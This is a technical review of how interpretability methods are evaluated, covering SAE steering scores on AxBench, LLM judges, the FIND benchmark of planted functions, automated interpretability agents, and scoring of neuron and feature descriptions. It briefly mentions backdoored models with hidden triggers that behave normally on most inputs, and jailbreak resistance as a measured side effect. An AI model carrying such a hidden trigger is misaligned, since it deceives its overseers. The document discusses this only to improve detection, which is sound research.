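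| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The score in the last row is somewhat optimistic because it uses whichever of several groups of features steered best for each SAE. Still, both ways of selecting features roughly doubled the score, which supports the claim that many SAE features have little effect on the output and lower the average score.

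They claim that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best steering features, but the number behind this claim, −0.07, relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could show small gains and still steer best after selection.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that statistical selection misses useful features. The usual practice is to choose the features whose activations correlate best with the wanted behaviour, but in its tests these are often not the best ones for steering. An SAE may split one concept over several features that point in similar directions, and the paper finds that features close to the direction of a trained probe steer about equally well. Steering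 with a single feature, as AxBench does, may therefore use only part of what the SAE learned about the concept.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma 2 9B and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest.

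They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a set share of the tokens, and tried thresholds from 5% to 95%. A feature that reacts to only one word will rarely pass such a threshold, but one that tracks the topic of a whole post can. SAE-A instead uses a feature's highest activation in a text. This difference may partly explain why selection by activations worked here and failed in AxBench.

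The match between a feature and a tag is a calibrated F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), with w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts in which the feature is present, FN the number of tagged posts in which it is absent, and FP the number of untagged posts in which it is present. The share of posts with the tag is π. The weight w adjusts the false positives to what they would be if every tag had the same share, π₀, so that common and rare tags are comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001.

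Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature is present in 80 of them and 99 others. The ordinary F1 is 160 / (160 + 99 + 20) = 0.57. Here w is about 10, so the calibrated score is 160 / (160 + 999 + 20) = 0.14. This heavy penalty pushes the method towards high thresholds, which pick out the posts that are mainly about baseball. It may look odd, because users often leave out tags for side topics, and many of the 99 posts may well mention baseball.

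They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. To steer, they clamped the feature, meaning that they fixed its value at α on every token and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. This works out as

new h = h + (α − current value of the feature) × decoder direction

This is the same as adding α times the direction, as AxBench does, except on the minority of tokens where the feature is already active.

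They tuned the procedure on layer 32 with seven of the forums, and held out layer 17 and the other four forums. On several forums, the steering score came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, around 0.6 on this model, but prompting still scored higher.

### What explains the higher score

Clamping probably isn't the reason, as Wu and colleagues had tried it and found that it scored below addition. The choice of strength probably isn't the reason either. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one for all features. But the AxBench paper says that it chose one for each concept, and Arad and colleagues did the same. Jørgensen and Hansen did use 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, so luck affected their choices less.

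In a more informative control, they steered in the same way with 100 random features and those features' Neuronpedia descriptions, and got scores roughly in line with the low ones in AxBench. The gain must therefore come mostly from which features they used and how they described them, and both seem to matter. The features their procedure picked steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia descriptions, so selection helps without new labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which is some evidence against the view that a feature's activations are a poor guide to how well it steers.

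The comparison with LoRA is much weaker. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE score comes from tags such as "china" or "dinosaur". The tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. LoRA would probably score higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train it on them. They also kept only the 50 tags for which the SAE had the best-matching features, whereas AxBench uses a fixed set of 500 concepts.

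Simpler labels might also be easier for the judge to recognise. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap in concept ratings between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, which wouldn't happen if the judge had scored both more leniently. This is a good argument that the features cause the topics named in their labels, but it doesn't show how SAEs compare with finetuning.

LoRA's published score may also be too low. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small LoRA on Gemma 2 2B scored 0.914 after a search for the learning rate that steers best, compared with 0.641 or less in AxBench's runs on that model. Bad settings can lower a finetuning method's score as easily as bad labels can lower an SAE's, and the gap between the two methods reappears if both are set up with equal care.

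Jørgensen and Hansen also tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs but did not manage to do it well, so the good results so far are from Gemma.

### The judge

All these scores depend on a language model's ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen print four answers that got a concept rating of 0 even though the topic seems to be present. One, steered towards "training", drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. Another, steered towards "cavalry", turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. A third, labelled "spain", contained a comment in Spanish.

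Some of these zeros are defensible. A horse, for example, isn't cavalry. One-word tags also lose their context, so a judge that sees only "training" may not connect it with weightlifting. In three of the four cases, the mistake didn't change the score, because the fluency or instruction rating was also 0. A concept rating of 1 would have raised only the horse answer's score, from 0 to 1.

The judge can also score answers too highly. A model steered towards dinosaurs was asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, and it suggested "Dino Academy" and "Jurassic Jigs" for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel". The judge gave the answer full marks for following the instruction and 1.5 overall.

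Several groups have compared such judges with people:

| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jørgensen and Hansen | small trial with Danish bachelor students | students rated some aspects higher; no clear bias found |
| *MetaSteer* (2026) | gpt-4o-mini and one person on 50 answers, half from AxBench | intraclass correlation of about 0.70 |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) | concept ratings on 432 answers from a different benchmark | correlation of 0.87 |

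The two studies that measured agreement found it fairly good, but only 25 of the answers behind the 0.70 figure came from AxBench, and one person rated them. A bias towards one kind of method would affect the results much more than random disagreement, which mostly averages out over hundreds of concepts. Only the student trial looked for such a bias, and it had too few people to rule one out. In the last study, agreement was 0.95 for the most specific concepts and about 0.84 for broader ones, so vague labels may make the ratings less reliable as well as the steering worse.

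### Later scores and side effects

Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard gives Arad and colleagues' filtered SAEs an average of 0.508, which covers only the two sets of concepts for Gemma 2 9B. On the same two sets, ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, the newer RePS vectors 0.758 and prompting 1.074. Taken at face value, these scores put SAEs with well-chosen features about level with the best single vector of early 2025 but below later ones.

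In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the concepts in AxBench. They used one strength per method, as Jørgensen and Hansen had said AxBench did. Neither SAE nor SAE-A appears in the paper's table of methods that raised the AxBench score of Gemma 2 2B by at least 0.1. The tests used the original descriptions and SAE-A's selection rule, so they confirm the low scores but do not test the proposed remedies.

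They also measured what AxBench leaves out, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method beats prompting on the AxBench score, but it did more damage elsewhere. On the 2B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11. Whenever a method that changes activations put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did, it also caused more side effects overall. Methods not trained on the model's output, including the SAEs, generally had the worst trade-offs.

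One possible response is to count an answer only if it meets a minimum quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tried this on 50 concepts, with a minimum score for both fluency and relevance. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 changed little, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same wherever a comparison was possible. Above 1.2, the strongest steering methods lost the most, and at 1.7 there was no concept on which every method passed.

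### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and don't expect it to be very useful in products.

Prompting is a fair baseline for someone who wants a chatbot to mention apple trees. That person doesn't need to know why prompting works, and has little reason to use a method that takes more resources and performs worse. The exceptions are tasks where prompting works badly, such as keeping a model off a topic when users tell it to ignore its instructions. On that task, the vectors of Wu, Yu and colleagues did better than prompting on the larger models.

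Comparing a feature with random features, or with the same feature under a wrong label, is a useful test of whether it stands for apple trees. Jørgensen and Hansen's features do well in these comparisons. Prompting is the wrong comparison for this purpose because a successful prompt shows that Gemma can write about apple trees, but not which feature is involved.

A shared list of concepts is a problem for this second purpose too, because methods that learn without labels find different features. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore tests each such method on the concepts it found itself, and trains difference-in-means on the same concepts for comparison. It also drops the instruction rating, because its models were not trained to follow instructions.

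## FIND: describing functions whose correct description is known

The AxBench dispute was partly about labels that nobody could check, because SAE features have no known correct descriptions. *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description; Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by replacing neurons with functions the researchers built themselves. An interpretability method can run a function on any input, and has access to the outputs but not the code. It then describes the function, and the researchers check the description against the rule they wrote.

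### The functions

The benchmark has 2,275 functions.

| Kind | Number | Simple example | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x → ax + b | noise, an interval with different values, two formulas combined |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | 70% apply one operation after another |
| Concept neurons | 200 | high output for words about road transport | 60 respond to either of two concepts |
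| Fact lookups | 75 | country → capital | 50 return "undefined" for one group, such as countries in Asia |

The complications imitate behavior that researchers have found in real networks, such as neurons that respond to two unrelated concepts. Among the numeric functions, 15% add random noise to the output. Another 15% return values close to the function's average over part of their input range, regardless of the formula. Another 15% are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula, and 15% add or multiply two formulas.

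The concept neurons and fact lookups run on Vicuna-13B, an open language model. For the road transport neuron, Vicuna's instructions are to answer 1 if a word is related to road transport and 0 if it isn't. The neuron's output is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers.

The answer key for these functions is therefore only as reliable as Vicuna. Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words for each of the 140 single concepts, and the neurons' average output was 0.85 for these words and 0.08 for unrelated words. But the hiking neuron's output was only 0.38 for its related words, and the output of the neuron for "the relationship of an element to its class" was 0.71 for unrelated words. An accurate description of either neuron's behaviour might differ from the official one.

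### From the first query to the score

Schwettmann and colleagues print a full run in which GPT-4 investigates the road transport neuron. They tell GPT-4 only that the function takes words and returns a number between 0 and 1 that reflects one or more concepts.

| Round | Words GPT-4 tried | Outputs above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41 |
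| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13 |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 |

After the third round, GPT-4 guessed that the concept was ground transport and chose the last five words to test that guess. It concluded that the function responds to "ground transportation vehicles". This description is close, but it would include trains, which scored only 0.13.

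To score a description, a second language model reads it and answers ten multiple-choice questions. Each question offers three words, one related to the true concept and two taken from other functions. For a Greek mythology neuron, the words might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". For a fact lookup, the options are pairs of inputs and outputs, such as Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. The score is the share of right answers, so random guessing scores about 33%.

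Schwettmann and colleagues finetuned Vicuna to act as the judge, because GPT-4 would have been expensive and OpenAI might retire it. When the judge read the true descriptions, it answered at least 95% of questions correctly for every kind of function. On 25 concept neurons and 25 fact lookups, its scores for GPT-4's descriptions correlated at about 0.9 with human judges' scores. They made no such comparison for string functions, which are harder for people to judge.

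They had also tried asking GPT-4 to compare each description with the true one, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. The multiple-choice test can distinguish them only if a wrong option is something like "airplane". Since the wrong options come from randomly chosen functions, most questions would not reveal that "transportation" is too broad.

For numeric and string functions, the method also writes code, which the researchers run. String code has to reproduce the function's output exactly on test inputs. Numeric code passes if

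average of (true value − predicted value)² / average of (true value)² < 0.1

over inputs from −128 to 128. This threshold can be generous too. In another printed run, the function stays at 9.7 until it drops steeply to 0.7 around x = 6. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so it had seen the drop, but it reported that it happens between −6 and 0. At x = 3, its code returns 0.7 where the true value is about 9.7. The formula nevertheless gives an error of only about 0.04, because both functions are flat and almost identical over the rest of the range.

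### Agents and example-based methods

Schwettmann and colleagues call GPT-4 in this role an automated interpretability agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own experiments and revises its hypothesis as results come in. Earlier methods mostly described a neuron in one pass from examples that activate it. The forerunner they compare against is MILAN, from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. It takes the 15 images that activate a vision neuron most, marks the regions where the neuron is active, and searches for the description d with the highest value of

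log p(d | regions) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The first term is high if people would probably describe those regions with d. The second raises the score of phrases that people rarely use, so that vague ones such as "similar color patterns" aren't always chosen. Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons. MILAN can't run further tests, so it can't correct a wrong first description. It described a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes, and it mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes.

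The entry labelled "MILAN" in FIND is a language model that works from examples, as the original MILAN does. It receives ten words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated, with the function's output for each. The third entry is an agent that starts with those ten words and can then run its own tests.

### Results from 2023

The table gives success rates in percent. The first two rows score code, and the others use the multiple-choice test.

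| Function type | GPT-4 agent | GPT-4, examples only | GPT-4 agent with examples | GPT-3.5 agent | Llama-2-70B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, code | 33 | – | – | 12 | 1 |
| String, code | 23 | – | – | 13 | 1 |
| String, description | 82 | – | – | 66 | 33 |
| Concept neurons | 56 | 89 | 89 | 39 | 34 |
| Fact lookups | 78 | 74 | 92 | 37 | 47 |

Schwettmann and colleagues say that the best agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately. That figure depends a lot on the scoring. On string functions, the same GPT-4 agent gets 23% when scored on exact code and 82% on the easier test of choosing between three options. A description like "reverses the word and changes some letters" might be enough to choose the right option but useless for writing the code. Guessing would score 33%, so the agent's 56% on concept neurons is only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect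 score. Llama-2 did no better than guessing, partly because it often made up the function's outputs without running it.

Giving GPT-4 ten example words raised its score on concept neurons from 56% to 89%, and letting it experiment afterwards did not raise the score further. Two of the ten words were related to the concept and came from lists that people had written for it. They were close to a hint, so the result doesn't show that examples are better than experiments in general. Without the examples, the agent began with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help to find a neuron for arachnids or for *The New York Times*. With them, the GPT-3.5 agent scored 88%, almost the same as GPT-4. The hard part was evidently finding a word that activates the neuron. For a real neuron, a search through a large dataset can find examples that do, though they may be messier.

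Experiments were more useful when the examples weren't hand-picked. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o random inputs and outputs from hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its descriptions stopped improving after about ten examples, while a statistical method designed for each task kept improving up to 100. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own inputs. It did worse when it only read the results of the same queries, so part of the benefit came from choosing them. Geng and colleagues also looked at 20 bad failures for each kind of function. With programs, 17 were needlessly complicated hypotheses, and with equations, 16 ignored some of the data.

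### The missed exception

The typical failure on FIND is a description that gets the main rule right but leaves out an exception. If a function maps countries to capitals but returns "undefined" for South American countries, an agent that tries France, Japan and Egypt will find a simple rule and may stop there. The agents were told in the prompt that there might be an exception and asked to describe it. They still almost always missed it, and Schwettmann and colleagues think the agents probably tested too few inputs. GPT-4 averaged only about four exchanges with a function before answering.

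The scoring barely penalises descriptions that miss an exception. Only two of the ten questions about such a function concern the exception, so these descriptions can still get 80%. Fact lookups with an exception even scored slightly higher than those without one. Numeric functions have a similar problem. If a function is |x| except on an interval 20 wide, where it returns the average, 64, code that ignores the interval has an error of at most about 0.05, half the threshold.

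This matters for safety work because the exception may be what the researcher is looking for. For example, a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally on nearly every input. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest asking more questions about the exception when the test is meant to focus on it. Scoring those questions separately would also help, since their results are hard to see in the average.

### Class names as an answer key

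The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each class. Training pushes that neuron to respond to its class, so the correct description is the class name, and nobody has to build a test function to know it. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used class names to check descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions the images that activate a neuron most and has GPT-3.5 summarise what the captions have in common. It then generates new images from each candidate description and uses the neuron's response to them to choose a description.

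They converted the descriptions and class names to vectors and measured the similarity between them. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.46 and MILAN 0.28 with one text model, but 0.829 and 0.821 with another measure. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random class name would score.

Bai and colleagues left out two well-known methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, because these choose their descriptions from a fixed list of concepts. If the list contains the class names, such a method has an advantage over MILAN, which generates its own descriptions. For a neuron whose class is "tabby cat", the method only has to rank that phrase above the other entries on its list. MILAN has to produce the phrase itself, and gets a lower score for "striped animals on sofas" even if that fits the images well. The advantage would disappear in a hidden layer, where the right concept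 may not be on the list.

A list of captions doesn't help much unless it is tailored to the answers. One variant of Describe-and-Dissect took its captions from a list of 20,000 common English words, and its score fell slightly, from 0.459 to 0.447. Single words were often too crude to describe what neurons in hidden layers responded to.

Descriptions of hidden neurons can also be checked against human-written ones, such as those used to train MILAN, but Bai and colleagues consider that dataset unreliable for comparing methods. They found that labelling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any real method did. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a generic word was the safest guess.

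### Newer models and agents

GPT-4 and Llama-2 are long out of date, so the scores above are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later researchers seem to have built new tests instead of running newer models on FIND. The test closest to FIND is AgenticInterpBench, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). It uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. The agent receives five input-output examples and a list of the components that matter. It can inspect and change their activations, and has to explain what each component does and what the transformer computes.

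| Model | Right task description | Right role for a component | Quality of component description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 79% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 25% | 67% | 0.25 |

There are five possible roles, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. A partly correct description scores 0.5 on the quality scale, so even the best agents were often wrong about details. The stronger models usually formed sensible first hypotheses. Most failures came later, when the agents planned incomplete tests or wrote code that crashed. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without an error. These numbers aren't comparable with FIND's, because the functions and judges are different and the agents can look inside the model.

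### Do these skills carry over to real neurons?

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. As with other benchmarks that use planted answers, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. In FIND, this is because every function has a short description, while a real neuron may not. A real neuron might respond to a dozen unrelated things, but no FIND neuron combines more than two concepts.

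There is some evidence that description methods rank similarly on artificial and real neurons. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built 85 artificial vision neurons, some of which respond to either of two concepts or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. They tested their agent, MAIA, on these and on 300 real neurons from three vision models. On both sets, MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as those of human experts using the same tools. But MAIA needed human guidance to avoid looking only for confirming evidence or drawing conclusions from a few images.

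Running a series of experiments on every neuron also takes a lot of resources. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for an SAE with thousands of features, though feasible once a researcher has narrowed them to a handful.

With real components, researchers can also check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human experts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports an agent that found neurons for Python syntax that people had already identified by hand. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's conclusions with six published circuit analyses and found reasons to distrust this kind of comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the position and role of individual attention heads. The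 agent made about 14 tool calls per component but matched the experts no better than a single pass over a fixed set of results. FIND's functions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them too, but its code can generate new numeric and string functions.

The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that declined to use the label would have received a lower score even though its description was more accurate. For real neurons, researchers therefore usually score a description by how well it predicts activations.

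## Scoring descriptions of real neurons and features

Researchers usually score a description of a real neuron or SAE feature in three steps. They run a large collection of texts through the model and record which ones activate the neuron most. A language model, the explainer, reads those texts and writes a short description, such as "words for colours". A second language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the neuron activates in new texts, and more accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

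### Simulation

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in both roles to describe neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. In their scoring method, simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

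r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, sᵢ is the prediction, and ā and s̄ are the averages. An invented example for the description "words for colours":

| Token | The | red | car | looks | pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 3 and 4, so r = 70 / √(48 × 120) = 0.92. The scorer missed the weak activation on "car" and the difference between "red" and "pink", but neither mistake lowers the score much. If the neuron had instead activated at 5 on "car" and not at all on "pink", the score would be 0.34.

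GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neurons' activations on them, but people still wrote better descriptions. OpenAI also acknowledged that the method describes only what activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the description would be the same in either case.

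### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE can have millions of features, and predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with yes/no questions. An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token, they argue, so the main thing a description has to get right is when the feature is active at all. A suitable score for yes/no questions is

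balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

In detection, the scorer predicts whether a whole text activates the feature. Suppose 10 texts activate a colour feature and 90 don't. If the scorer accepts 7 of the 10 and rejects 81 of the 90, balanced accuracy is (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8. A scorer that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Paulo and colleagues test each feature on 100 texts of each kind, so balanced and ordinary accuracy are the same.

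In fuzzing, the scorer receives texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. If the feature activates on "red" in "She painted the old door red", highlighting "red" is correct and highlighting "door" is wrong. If the scorer accepts 9 of 10 correct highlightings and rejects 6 of 10 wrong ones, the score is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

A difference between the two scores can show what a description is missing. Suppose a feature activates on "the", but only in legal contracts, and the description is just "the word 'the'". The scorer will do well at fuzzing because the description names the right token. In detection, it will accept nearly every English text and score about 0.5, because the description leaves out the context.

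| Method | Cost per 100,000 features, with a 70B Llama model as scorer | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |

For the human ratings, people compared 81 descriptions with texts that activate the feature. An even cheaper method, at about $50, uses a small model to convert the description and the text to vectors, then measures how similar the vectors are. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.32.

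Descriptions of more recent SAE features get moderate scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the median scores were 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The paper concludes that most of the descriptions are faithful, which seems generous. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that simulation adds a second model nobody fully understands, so a high score could come from that model's skill at spotting patterns rather than from the description.

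### Testing OpenAI's best descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits it and nothing else. To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit.

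precision = share of the strings fitting the description that activate the neuron

recall = share of the strings activating the neuron that fit the description

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. About a third of the strings that fit a description failed to activate its neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron didn't fit the description. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to colour words, didn't activate on "magenta" but did activate in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. The standard is strict, because any activation above zero counts. Still, the descriptions were much better than chance. Their F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons.

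These descriptions had high simulation scores because OpenAI computed each score on only ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but this affects the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". Otherwise the description can get a perfect score. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

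In a second test, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to check whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its value in "The year after 2023 is" with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model write 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they also swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently the descriptions tied them to a concept, then swapped the top K percent. The tasks involved things such as numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

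On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons. For numbers, the chosen neurons did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation had about 80% of the effect of swapping all of them. Better groups of neurons therefore existed, but the descriptions didn't identify them.

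This second test goes beyond what OpenAI had claimed for its descriptions. But the result matters to anyone who wants to use the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, since choosing neurons at random would usually work about as well.

Some of the trouble comes from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of the OpenAI descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) takes a step in that direction by using a structured language.

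### Describing what a feature does

The dispute over steering with SAEs involved features that respond to a concept without making the model write about it. Some features respond to one concept and make the model write about another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition, but makes the model more likely to write about war. This suggests that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A description based only on the activating texts would miss the connection to war.

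The paper proposes two ways to describe how a feature affects the model's output. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 tokens it promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Both take much less compute than searching a large corpus for activating texts.

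Gur-Arieh and colleagues test descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continues prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up. A judge sees those texts next to texts from two random features and has to pick the set that matches the description, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

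Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined all three sources usually did best on both. On the output test, even the best methods reached only about 66% for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers, which means that many descriptions failed to identify what the feature does.

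Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13, they had no clear connection. By this count, a single description from activating texts would miss something for 59 of the features.

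A feature's effect on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their dataset activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output-based descriptions and promoted tokens of 1,850 dead features. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one other token, so it is unclear how often these features would matter in ordinary text.

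Paulo and colleagues score output descriptions by asking how much easier it becomes to guess the description after reading the steered text:

score = average of [ log P(description | steered text) − log P(description | normal text) ]

They compare features at equal steering strength, because strong enough steering makes almost any feature's effect obvious. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this measure. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the description of its activating texts got a detection score of only 0.6. A low fuzzing or detection score can therefore mean that the explainer described the texts that activate the feature when it should have described the feature's effect on the model's output.

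### Separating the kinds of failure

Another way to test a description is to generate new inputs from it and check whether they activate the neuron, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do in their input test. *CoSy*, by Kopf and colleagues (2024), does this for neurons in vision models, comparing their activations on generated images with those on other images. Generated inputs can include cases that a small sample of natural data would miss, such as "2001" in the example above. But Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, point out that such tests for language models often use only 5 to 20 texts, with rigid sentence structures.

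FADE combines a test of this kind with three others, so that a bad result also indicates what went wrong:

| Measure | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the description activate the feature more than random texts? | 2 × AUROC − 1, ignoring the sign |
| Responsiveness | Among natural texts, do those with the concept activate it more? | 2 × AUROC − 1, ignoring the sign |
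| Purity | Do the strongest activations come only from texts with the concept? | average precision |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature make the model write about the concept? | (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if negative |

In the last row, R₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is switched off, and R is the highest share at any other setting. For average precision, the texts are sorted from strongest activation to weakest. Each text with the concept is scored by the share of texts, up to and including it, that have the concept, and average precision is the mean of these scores.

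Responsiveness and purity are computed from the same texts but can differ greatly when a concept is rare. Suppose 10 texts contain the concept and 1,000 don't, and 20 of the 1,000 activate the feature more strongly than all 10. The AUROC is 0.98, so responsiveness is 0.96. But someone looking through the feature's strongest examples would see 20 texts without the concept before the first one with it, and purity is only about 0.21.

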